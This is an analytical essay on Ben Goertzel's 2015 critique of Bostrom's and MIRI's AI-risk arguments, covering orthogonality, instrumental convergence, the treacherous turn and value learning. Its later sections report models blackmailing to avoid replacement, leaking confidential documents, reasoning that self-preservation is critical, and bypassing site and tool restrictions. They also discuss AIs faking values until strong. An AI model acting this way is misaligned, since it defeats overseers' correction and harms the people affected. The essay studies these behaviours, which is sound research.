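# Ben Goertzel's 2015 critique of Bostrom's Superintelligence and of MIRI's arguments about AI risk

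## What was Goertzel answering, and how much of it did he accept?

In 2015 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* in the peer-reviewed Journal of Evolution and Technology (volume 25, issue 2). The essay is largely a review of two books: *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a collection of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both warn that building one could end the human race. Goertzel agreed that it could, but objected that they move from saying it could to saying it probably would without good grounds.

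Goertzel had a professional stake in the debate. He develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general ability at about the human level or beyond, and in 2015 his work centred on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Restrictions of the kind Bostrom discusses would have applied to projects like his. He had also worked with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for AI. In his 2010 blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he recounts that the institute and his company Novamente provided seed money for OpenCog in 2008. During that period he held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus, and stayed on as an adviser.

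In 2015 Goertzel remarked that Bostrom's book had helped persuade Elon Musk to give $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on making AI beneficial. By Goertzel's account, the two largest shares went to organizations on the other side of the debate, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI. Goertzel's stake does not make his arguments wrong, but it matters most where he weighs the benefits of AGI against its risks, because he admits that he relies on intuition there.

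### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had set out the two theses at the core of his case in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and he reused that paper's title for chapter 7 of the book. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can use that skill to look for a cure for a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming better at planning does not by itself change its final goals. He says "more or less" to allow for odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

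Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. Even if any fully rational being would grasp those truths and act on them, he argues, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. The thesis concerns what is possible, and he notes that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose. He does think a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values.

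Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same few intermediate goals, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. He describes five. The first is self-preservation, because an agent that survives can keep working toward its final goals. The second is goal-content integrity, which means preventing changes to those final goals, because the agent will keep working toward them only if it still has them. The third is cognitive enhancement, which leads to better decisions, and the fourth is better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. The fifth is acquiring resources, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

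The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the result is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Even this agent could keep using resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds a little less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if its goals give it nothing better to do.

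Orthogonality means people cannot assume that a clever superintelligence would be kind, and convergence means that even one with a pointless goal might not leave them alone. The argument also needs a premise about power, which the philosopher John Danaher drew out in a reconstruction of the book's chapter 8 on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The first superintelligence, simply by being first, could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future alone. It could easily have a final goal foreign to human concerns, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. Human beings are made of usable atoms and depend on many more resources around them. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

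That conclusion is about what could happen, but Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since added a claim about practice. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that superintelligences built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. They argue that the danger comes from indifference to people and doesn't require malice.

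### Whose ideas were they?

Goertzel found little in Bostrom's book that was conceptually new. He said Yudkowsky had already put forward all its big ideas in mailing lists, blog posts and online essays, and that Bostrom had contributed the rigour of a first-rate analytic philosopher. Goertzel is more careful in the essay's abstract, where he credits Yudkowsky with "nearly all" the core ideas, "previously or concurrently". In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he again makes the claim about "every single idea".

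Bostrom's papers support part of this. In 2003 Bostrom cited Yudkowsky for the proposal that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and for an experiment on whether a confined AI could talk its way out. But for instrumental convergence, Bostrom credits two "pioneering papers" by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, and Goertzel himself traces the idea to Omohundro. The origin of the paperclip example is unsettled. In March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned on the Extropians mailing list a mind devoted to manufacturing paperclips. Bostrom's paper appeared online about five months later, but he must have written it some time before he presented it that summer.

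Yudkowsky may well have been ahead of Bostrom on most points, but many of the ideas are older than either man's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. It stops in 1993, three years before Yudkowsky wrote his first well-known essay on the subject. It begins with Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on the planet. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere with every part of human life. This is an early example of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine meets the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate. The statistician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in 1959. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977),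 a program improves itself, adopts self-preservation and resource acquisition as subgoals, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had passed from person to person over many decades.

Who had the ideas first affects how Goertzel reads Bostrom, though not whether the ideas are true. He thinks Yudkowsky's blunter wording shows the essence of what both men claim, so he writes one list of beliefs for the two of them.

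### The six tenets

Goertzel calls his summary a bit crude. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Known physics very probably allows superintelligence.
2. A very likely route to it is to create machines that improve themselves, such as programs that modify their own code.
3. Humans will usually find it very hard to predict the course of a self-improving, superhuman intelligence.
4. A human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up no longer pursuing them.
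5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little consonance with human values.
6. Quite likely this would be the end of the human race, because such a superintelligence would have no more reason to care about people than builders have to care about the ants under a construction site.

Goertzel tends to agree with the first four tenets, partly with the fifth, and "not so much" with the sixth. As he says, this puts him very close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky by the standards of 2015, when most people would have found even the first highly questionable.

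Goertzel also agreed with Bostrom that the step from human-level AI to radically superhuman AI would more likely take years than decades. He expected it to take significantly less than the 16 years between the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predicted dates for human-level AI (2029) and a world-transforming Singularity (2045). He expected human-level AGI within one to two decades, sooner than did most of the experts in the surveys Bostrom cites. He also accepted that the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be more like the gap between humans and mice than the gap between Einstein and the village idiot.

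The agreement on speed makes Goertzel's own programme somewhat harder to carry out. In the 2010 post he proposed that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and only then decide whether to go further. If superintelligence follows human-level AI within a few years, researchers have to do most of that learning before AI reaches human level. He argued in 2010 that progress to the level of a highly intelligent human would be fairly gradual, which would leave time for this work.

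Goertzel's doubts begin with the fifth tenet. He expects the values of real AIs to grow out of their contact with the people who build and teach them, so he does not treat those AIs as random draws from all possible minds. He also questions the sixth tenet, arguing that even indifferent AGIs might go somewhere humans can't detect and leave humanity alone. He claims only that nobody can put a high probability on their doing harm.

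### Did Bostrom hold these views?

Tenet 4, about lost goals, describes Bostrom's view badly. Goertzel supports it with a footnote citing chapter 7 of the book, where he reports Bostrom as holding that intelligent systems tend to adopt intermediate goals that secure power for them, and that superintelligences will pursue a broad variety of final goals, possibly non-anthropomorphic ones. That is a reasonable summary of Bostrom, but it contains nothing about goals changing, and it would also fit an AI that had wanted only paperclips from the start.

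Bostrom argued nearly the reverse about goal change. In the simplest version of his argument, from a 2003 paper, a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will at least not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. He compares it to a friend, since someone who is trying to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. In 2012 he called the preservation of final goals "in a sense even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental aim, because a software agent can switch bodies or copy itself and still have its goals carried forward.

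Bostrom allows exceptions in which an agent would change its final goals. It might adopt a new one so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, because others have preferences about what its goals should be, or because it already has the goal of becoming compassionate. It might also discard part of its goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In these cases the change serves what the agent already values. Bostrom also warns that a digital mind copied from a human brain could have its values corrupted by accident, during the copying or during later enhancement. The 2003 argument has a limit that suits Goertzel, because Bostrom applies it to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and says that humans may not have one. But Bostrom does not claim in any of this that a self-modifying AI will probably lose its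 goals.

The tenet describes MIRI's position more accurately. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky writes that one easy way to wipe out humanity is with a self-modifying system that "does not maintain an invariant optimization target", such as one produced by directed evolution. In January 2015 MIRI released *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares treat an agent's reasoning about its own future versions as one of the problems to solve before an intelligence explosion can be made safe. Yet MIRI's researchers also shared Bostrom's argument that a capable agent would have reason to keep its goals. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues illustrate it with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. MIRI's worry was about engineering, because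 a carelessly built agent might fail to keep its goals even though it had reason to.

In the section after the six tenets, Goertzel reports Bostrom's view that superintelligences will generally look after "the integrity of their goal content", and disputes it. So when he agrees that a self-modifying AI will probably leave its first goals behind, he is mostly restating his own view, not accepting Bostrom's. The mistake matters because the two views call for different precautions. If goals drift, good initial goals guarantee little, and people have reason to stay involved as the AI develops. If goals persist, an error in the first version may be permanent, as with the paperclip maximizer that resists correction, so people need to take care before they switch the system on.

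The tenet about human extinction, number 6, is also stronger than what Bostrom wrote. Goertzel concedes that no sentence in the book states that AGI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. He infers the view from Bostrom's tone, his choice of topics and a chapter title, "Is the default outcome doom?" The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the central thesis as a claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. A default outcome is what happens if nobody manages to prevent it. Goertzel includes that condition earlier in the essay, where he describes Bostrom as predicting disaster unless "extremely particular conditions" are met, but he omits it from the tenet. In 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea",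 the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race, but five years later he read the book as a more rigorous version of that idea.

The list also leaves out the premise about power that Danaher puts first. Ants under a construction site are helpless because nothing on the site can stop the builders. A superintelligence with rivals of similar strength would be in a different position. Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that other powerful agents complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways he did not fully understand. Goertzel, who hoped for many AGIs in many hands, could have used that point against the sixth tenet, but he argued mostly about which goals a superintelligence would have.

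## Does high intelligence make some goals unlikely?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could "in principle" exist, and Goertzel thought those two words made it almost useless. He wrote that, according to classical thermodynamics, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. Nobody worries about this, because the same physics makes it extremely unlikely. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe.

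That is a fair question, and the orthogonality thesis does not answer it. But the comparison with thermodynamics helps Goertzel less than he supposes. Physicists have a theory for working out how unlikely the chicken is, but nobody has one for how rare paperclip-loving superintelligences are. The chicken is also unlikely only as an accident, just as wind will never assemble scrap metal into an airliner even though factories build airliners all the time. Engineers would build superintelligences too, so the goals of these systems depend on what the engineers intend and how far the result can differ from it.

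Goertzel also objected that "level of intelligence" is not well defined. He argued that minds may differ in so many ways that no single ranking makes the most sense, and that some kinds of intelligence may be very bad at working out how to achieve certain goals. That could well be true, but a mind can have a goal it is bad at achieving. Goertzel himself relied on levels when he agreed that a superintelligence would be to humans roughly what humans are to mice. Earlier in the same essay, he praised the philosopher David Chalmers for showing that the vagueness of "intelligence" is no objection to the arguments for a Singularity. By the same reasoning, it is no objection to Bostrom's arguments.

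### What the thesis is for

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, defended the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, shortly before Bostrom's book came out. He defines intelligence as efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because of the odd cases Bostrom had allowed for, but claims that otherwise highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Anyone who denies this has to name a goal that no efficient agent could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and huge resources trying to build one.

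Armstrong then asks whether people could build such agents. Suppose they can build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. They could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would ask the oracle about each option and pick the one that best served its goal, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could never have a bad goal must therefore also think that nobody could build an oracle. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, but do not prove it.

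In a note on an earlier draft of the paper, Armstrong says he is arguing against the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". He wrote mainly for philosophers, and would count the paper a success if it forced people who hold that view to argue for it. For AI designers, he says in the published version, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals, so they have to work carefully to put good goals in. He accepts that a real team would probably train its AI toward a narrow target in the space of goals, which is close to what Goertzel expected.

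Bostrom's orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, even if it says nothing about probabilities. But Goertzel makes a weaker claim, that a superintelligence made by people probably wouldn't have a monstrous goal, and he is right that Bostrom needs more than the thesis to refute it.

### From possible to highly probable

Goertzel had made this complaint before. In his 2010 post on the "Scary Idea", he said he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Singularity Institute's view, so he put one together from four claims he had picked up in discussion:

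- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a rough copy of them would soon diverge.
- An AGI above a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it.
- Unless its makers had started from a provably friendly design, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

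Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other claims. He argued that human values had changed many times and seemed fairly robust. He had no strong sense of the odds that a fast takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out well.

By 2015 Goertzel had reduced the argument to three steps. First, many possible minds would be far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them. Second, it is "[possible/highly probable]" that the AGIs people create, and their descendants, will be like that. Third, such AGIs will probably do bad things to humans. The square brackets are his, and they mark where he thinks the argument shifts from one claim to the other. He accepts the second step with the word "possible", but then the argument shows only that disaster is possible. The "highly probable" version needs support, and the support he kept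 hearing was the claim about random minds. Real AGIs will not be random draws, and even their descendants will have developed from a particular starting point.

Goertzel is right that AI developers don't create minds at random, but they could still fail to produce the goals they intend. MIRI's current argument doesn't depend on random minds. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals, and gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like current methods. Goertzel had to infer Bostrom's view of the odds from Bostrom's tone, but MIRI states its view outright. To answer MIRI, Goertzel would have to show that current methods can get a superintelligence's goals close enough to the intended ones, not just that the results wouldn't be random.

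Goertzel wrote that uncertainty about these outcomes "doesn't merit assignment of a high probability" to disaster. The same uncertainty doesn't justify a low probability either, and Goertzel came close to saying so in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog, if people raised it properly, would turn out benevolent and help bring about a good Singularity, but he could fully defend only the claim that this seemed plausible. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition", he told Muehlhauser.

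Goertzel thought the two sides still needed different amounts of evidence. He said that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but getting someone else's project banned takes either a nearly ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is probably right as a description of politics. But Goertzel granted that AGI might kill people who never agreed to it, and his point is a weaker guide to what people ought to do about a project like that.

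### Would a superintelligence keep a stupid goal?

In the same dialogue, Goertzel proposed a rival to orthogonality, the Interdependency Thesis. He claimed that in the actual world, a mind's level of intelligence will correlate strongly with how likely it is to have particular goals. He therefore thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to have a really stupid goal, such as tiling the cosmos with Mickey Mice. He complained that Bostrom gave no evidence that a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, would be easier to build into a superintelligence than human values. Calculating pi doesn't require a superintelligence, he argued, so one built for that purpose and connected to the real world would very likely end up pursuing a less idiotic goal.

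Muehlhauser could not see why a highly intelligent system would judge its goal stupid, since it would need some standard to judge by. If its only goal is to calculate pi, that goal is the standard, and calculating pi is a good use of its time. If it judges by something else it cares about, then pi was never its only goal. A reader commented below the dialogue that people already devote themselves happily to pi, devising algorithms for it, building supercomputers to run them and looking for patterns in the digits. Those people also care about other things, but they show that an intelligent mind can stay interested in pi.

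Goertzel put the point better in 2015, when he said that a complex part of the universe was very unlikely to organize itself into a massively superhuman mind with such a stupid goal. This version is about how minds come into being, so it doesn't require an AI to judge its own goal silly. But it is still only a hunch about self-organization, whereas in Bostrom's story programmers build the paperclip maximizer and make a mistake.

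In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel offers some evidence for his conclusion that intelligence and values "aren't orthogonal". He points out that mammals are more generally intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also tend to be more compassionate, and that humans have a broader compassion than most other mammals. He adds that people can influence the behaviour of language models by training them, which he takes as a hint that AIs can learn values. He had been much less sure in 2010, when he thought that real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe but was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

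These arguments don't affect the thesis about what is possible, and Goertzel agrees that "in theory, yes", an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid value system. The animals are some evidence about what is likely, but only a little, because mammals are one branch of life with a shared history of raising their young, which machines lack. Within our own species, the link between intelligence and values looks weak. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of brilliant scientists that runs from the humanitarian Darwin through the vindictive Newton to Shirō Ishii, one of his examples of genuine evil. The point about language models seems to work against Goertzel, because if training can push the same model toward different values, its intelligence doesn't determine them.

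### Are the convergent subgoals really convergent?

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, does concern likelihood. Bostrom argued that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue his five subgoals, because these serve a "wide range" of final goals. Goertzel asked whether those phrases meant 90 per cent of agents, 10 per cent or .01 per cent. He argued that nobody knows enough to say, and that agents with entirely different values might be far more numerous, or more likely.

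In a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel had accepted that some subgoals would be useful for many final goals, but he didn't see why many agents would therefore adopt them, unless something like natural selection was producing the agents. Muehlhauser answered that planning is enough, because an intelligent system works out what will serve its goals instead of following fixed rules, and so will find the useful subgoals. If programmers hard-wired rules against those subgoals, he said, a superhuman AGI would see that it could achieve its goals better by inventing a way around the rules.

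Muehlhauser's answer supplies the missing step, at least for agents that plan toward goals. It doesn't give a percentage of all possible agents, but that figure would be of little use because, as Goertzel himself says, people will not be choosing from all possible agents.

Goertzel also found Bostrom's list of subgoals suspiciously human. He compared Bostrom to a dog predicting that future super-dogs will care mainly about sex, meat and running around in the fields. He suggested that superintelligences might fuse into one distributed mind with no self to protect, and that advanced technology might make resources so abundant that nobody bothers to accumulate them. The warning is reasonable, but Bostrom gets his list by asking what would be useful, not by looking at what humans want, and humans may want resources for the same reason. Abundance wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from accumulating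 resources, since even Bostrom's agent with only 32 paperclips to make could always use more.

One of Goertzel's arguments against convergence is about competition. Omohundro had argued that systems with a drive to preserve themselves are more likely to survive. Goertzel asks us to imagine two powerful AGIs in a contest. System A will build any successor it can devise, while System B will build only successors that continue its own identity. System A has more designs to choose from, so it is more likely to find a winning one. A system that builds only successors with the same fixed goal has the same disadvantage as System B. If superintelligences ever do struggle for power, Goertzel concludes, one might expect the winners to be systems that don't care about preserving their identity or goals and simply build the most powerful successors they can.

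If Goertzel is right, self-preservation and goal-content integrity would drop out of Bostrom's five subgoals, but the other three would stay. A system whose goal is to build the most powerful successor possible still needs better thinking, better technology and a great deal of matter and energy. Goertzel asks why a universe full of such systems should be hostile to ordinary humans. The obvious answer is resources, because in Bostrom's argument people die when an AI takes what they need to live, whether or not it keeps its original goal. Competition would also preserve at least the goal of building a stronger successor, because System A's line keeps winning only while each new system has that goal.

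Goertzel did not think a simple contest between AGIs was very likely. Muehlhauser had agreed in 2012, and said that the case for convergent subgoals did not depend on such a contest. Without the contest, system A has no advantage, and Bostrom's original reason for an agent to keep its goals still applies: an agent that wants paperclips gains nothing by building a stronger agent that doesn't want them.

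### Minds without fixed goals

All these arguments assume that a superintelligence would have final goals, which Goertzel also doubted. He preferred the idea of open-ended intelligence, which he took from David Weinbaum (known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process, with no goal set in advance, in which many different agents interact, coordinate more and more closely, and so form new and larger individuals. They see this process in the evolution of life, brain development, beehives and human societies.

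Goertzel gives the example of a child growing up. She gets better at obtaining what she already wanted, but she also becomes interested in fundamentally different things, partly through her own growth and partly through what she learns from other people and the world. He thinks an AGI could develop in the same way, dropping old goals and forming new ones, unless its makers had designed it to maximize its original goals no matter what.

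If minds generally work like this, both of Bostrom's theses are weaker. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently, whereas Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". The convergence thesis is based on what would serve an agent's final goal, but a mind that keeps rewriting its goals has less reason to protect its current ones, and its behavior is harder to predict.

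But Goertzel admits that his own project, OpenCog, didn't fit the theory of open-ended intelligence. He and his colleagues built it around specific, formally stated goals, and he calls it "far more goal-driven than any human being". For practical work he still defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He answers that formal goals guide a real OpenCog system without strictly controlling it, and may end up as scaffolding for starting a more open-ended intelligence. He may be right, but he gives no example of an AI that has outgrown its formal goals. In his 2025 reply he describes today's language models, too, as architectures that pursue narrow rewards for narrow goals. Weinbaum agreed with Bostrom that treating intelligent agents as goal-driven machines was a very dangerous path, though he blamed a distorted idea of intelligence and not the technology.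 The theory therefore offers no reassurance if companies build goal-driven machines anyway.

It isn't clear that open-ended minds would be safer, either. The best example of an open-ended process is evolution, which Goertzel calls extremely cruel and wasteful by his own ethical standards. He hopes that AI development can be as open-ended as evolution without being as cruel, but nothing in the theory ensures this.

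### What language models have done so far

In 2015 neither side had AI systems to test their arguments on. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put 16 language models into simulated workplaces where they could do harm. In one test, a model was going to be replaced by a newer system and could resort to blackmail. According to a summary by Tonny Sluijs, most of the models still chose blackmail when the researchers told them that the replacement had identical goals.

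Bostrom's reason for self-preservation should not apply to that version of the test. If an agent wants to survive only so that someone will keep working toward its goals, a successor with the same goals is just as good. One Claude model reasoned that it could not verify the claim about the replacement, as Bostrom's agent might. But it also reasoned that "self-preservation is critical", as if survival mattered for its own sake. In another test, the researchers guaranteed that the model would continue to operate, and a competitor asked it for confidential defence blueprints that would help with its original goal. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time, so a conflict over goals was enough to cause leaks even without a threat to the model's survival.

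Anthropic later looked for the source of the blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes it came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If Anthropic is right, the blackmail is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models were largely repeating a story about AI rather than reasoning that survival is useful. It also supports Goertzel's view that AIs take their values from the human world, although they can learn harmful behavior such as blackmail from it too. In later case studies, Anthropic describes models that act against a user's instructions on motives of their own, such as protecting another model, a goal that isn't on Bostrom's list of subgoals.

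The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involve real websites and look more like instrumental reasoning. The company reported in October that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In several of the incidents, Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle and found a way past it, which is what Muehlhauser had told Goertzel to expect from a superhuman AGI. None of the four kinds of incident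 involved Claude trying to keep itself running or hoard resources.

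## Can people teach an AI human values, and would they notice if they had failed?

Goertzel expected AIs to take their values from the people who build and teach them, so his case depends on that teaching working. Bostrom thought it could fail badly. He illustrates one kind of failure, perverse instantiation, with an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI paralyses their faces into constant smiles. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. Each correction leaves another loophole, because only someone who shares the human background to a short instruction will take it in its usual sense.

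Goertzel accepted the point about short instructions but thought it refuted only "certain simplistic approaches", in which programmers write down an explicit goal or reward for the AI to maximize. Another kind of AI might learn complex values by interacting with people. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explained that OpenCog's top-level goals are meant to point it toward ideas from human culture that a few words can express only roughly. He admitted that such an AI could still learn the wrong lessons. Learned goals can have loopholes too, since an AI that learns from its teachers' approval might pursue the approval itself.

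Richard Loosemore, another critic of these thought experiments, had a better reason to doubt them. Kaj Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, explains it with an AI that learns to carry out harder and harder requests, from stacking a red block on a green one to writing a sonnet and discussing its wording. This requires the AI to understand a great deal about what people mean. If it then responded to "maximize human happiness" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip, it would be ignoring the kind of context it had relied on all along. An AI that ignored context would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block. Sotala, who had previously argued MIRI's side, agreed that the standard stories are misleading in this way.

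Loosemore's argument makes it likely that a capable AI would understand what people want, but such an AI can still act against those wishes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, quote typical reasoning from the blackmail test that Anthropic ran in its simulated workplaces. The model understood the rule against blackmail, noting that using a man's affair as leverage could count as blackmail and calling this "an ethical gray area". It then argued that the stakes were high because decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its goal.

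Sotala separates two claims that he thinks MIRI's side had conflated. The first is that an indifferent AI can be dangerous, which he thinks most people would accept. The second, the difficulty thesis, is that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful, well-designed attempts may fail. Sotala once held the difficulty thesis because human values are complex and losing even one of them might be catastrophic. He later adopted a weak difficulty thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalize than most other concepts. He changed his mind partly because learning algorithms given fairly simple language tasks turned out to build up a picture of the world as a side effect. That is good evidence that AIs can learn complicated concepts, but weaker evidence that they will adopt the values they learn about.

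### Learning values or faking them

Bostrom also worried about the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough. Goertzel replied in 2015 that nobody could rule this out but there was no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested experiments on AIs below human level to learn what makes them turn and whether a close relationship with their creators makes it less likely. Bostrom expected trial and error to play only a limited role in controlling a superintelligence. An AI that is waiting to turn will behave like an honest one in tests, but experiments could still catch an AI that turned too early.

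*Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) presents two theses that Goertzel considered more solid than Bostrom's and had already set out in an essay for the IEET. One of them, the Value Learning Thesis, concerns an AI that develops from below human level to human level while its teachers consistently teach it some variety of human values, both in the abstract and through real interactions with people. The AI has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel claims that such an AI will very probably come to genuinely hold human values.

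Goertzel's reason is that for a mind with limited resources, having human values is much easier than faking them. Human values are a complicated set of connected judgments, and a faker would have to keep both its real values and its pretended ones consistent with everything it said and did. He compares this to how a "web of lies" soon gets very complicated. He adds that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He admits that the thesis might hold for some AI designs and not others, and he wanted researchers to find out which.

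*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) names the opposite of Bostrom's treacherous turn the "sordid stumble". In its account of Bostrom's scenario, the AI at first does only simple things that people like. It then realizes that its values differ from theirs and that they would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew, so it pretends to share their values. Finally, it becomes strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel doubts the middle stage. He expects an AI with bad values to do something people dislike before it has learned that they dislike it or how to hide it. People would then have time to correct the AI.

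The argument is plausible for a clumsy AI with little computing power, but pretending may be easier than Goertzel thinks. A useful AI already has to work out what people want. If it has other goals, it can do what people want until it no longer needs to, without inventing an elaborate false story. A person can also behave convincingly for years without sharing the feelings that usually produce the behavior. Sotala describes an acquaintance, very high on the psychopathy spectrum, who had been successful and even charismatic despite believing until a rather late age that people cried only as a social strategy to win sympathy.

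An AI could also turn against people without ever having lied, so teachers looking for lies would find none. In one of Bostrom's versions, the AI becomes clever enough to find new ways of achieving its goal that are much nastier than the old ones. An AI that wants smiles might tell good jokes while it is weak and paralyse faces only later, when it can. Sotala's more general degrees of freedom thesis holds that an AI could learn human-like values, show them in every test, and still extend them to new situations in a way most people would reject. He suggests that many people behave well only because others hold them accountable, so an AI might drop its good behavior as it gained power. Or it might lack needs that shape human values. A reader of Goertzel's essay pointed out that an AI does not eat, so it might come to value a cow's life as highly as a person's much sooner than humans would.

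### An AI that outgrows its upbringing

Goertzel's second thesis, the Value Evolution Thesis, covers what happens after an AI reaches human level. He supposes that by then the AI has human values and believes that a mind's pattern matters, not the material it runs on. He also supposes that it improves itself cautiously, studying each change first and undoing any that are obviously bad. Under these conditions, he claims, the range of minds it could become will closely resemble the range that humans could become if they started with the same values and improved their own brains just as cautiously.

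Goertzel expects the AI's values to end up radically different from current human values, because each version may be acceptable to the one before it but outrageous to its distant ancestors. He says this doesn't worry him, since today's values would look archaic in a thousand years even without AI.

In his case against Bostrom, Goertzel relies on a good upbringing to make AIs safe, yet he expects them to outgrow what they have learned. He avoids an outright contradiction by changing what counts as success. The AI doesn't have to keep our values, as long as it ends up with values we might have reached ourselves. But people who improve their own brains change along with their values, while people who watch an AI improve itself may be left behind. For example, improved humans might eventually stop caring about unimproved ones. Nobody would suffer from this if everyone had chosen to improve,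 but if only the AI had, its arrival at the same values could be a disaster for everyone else.

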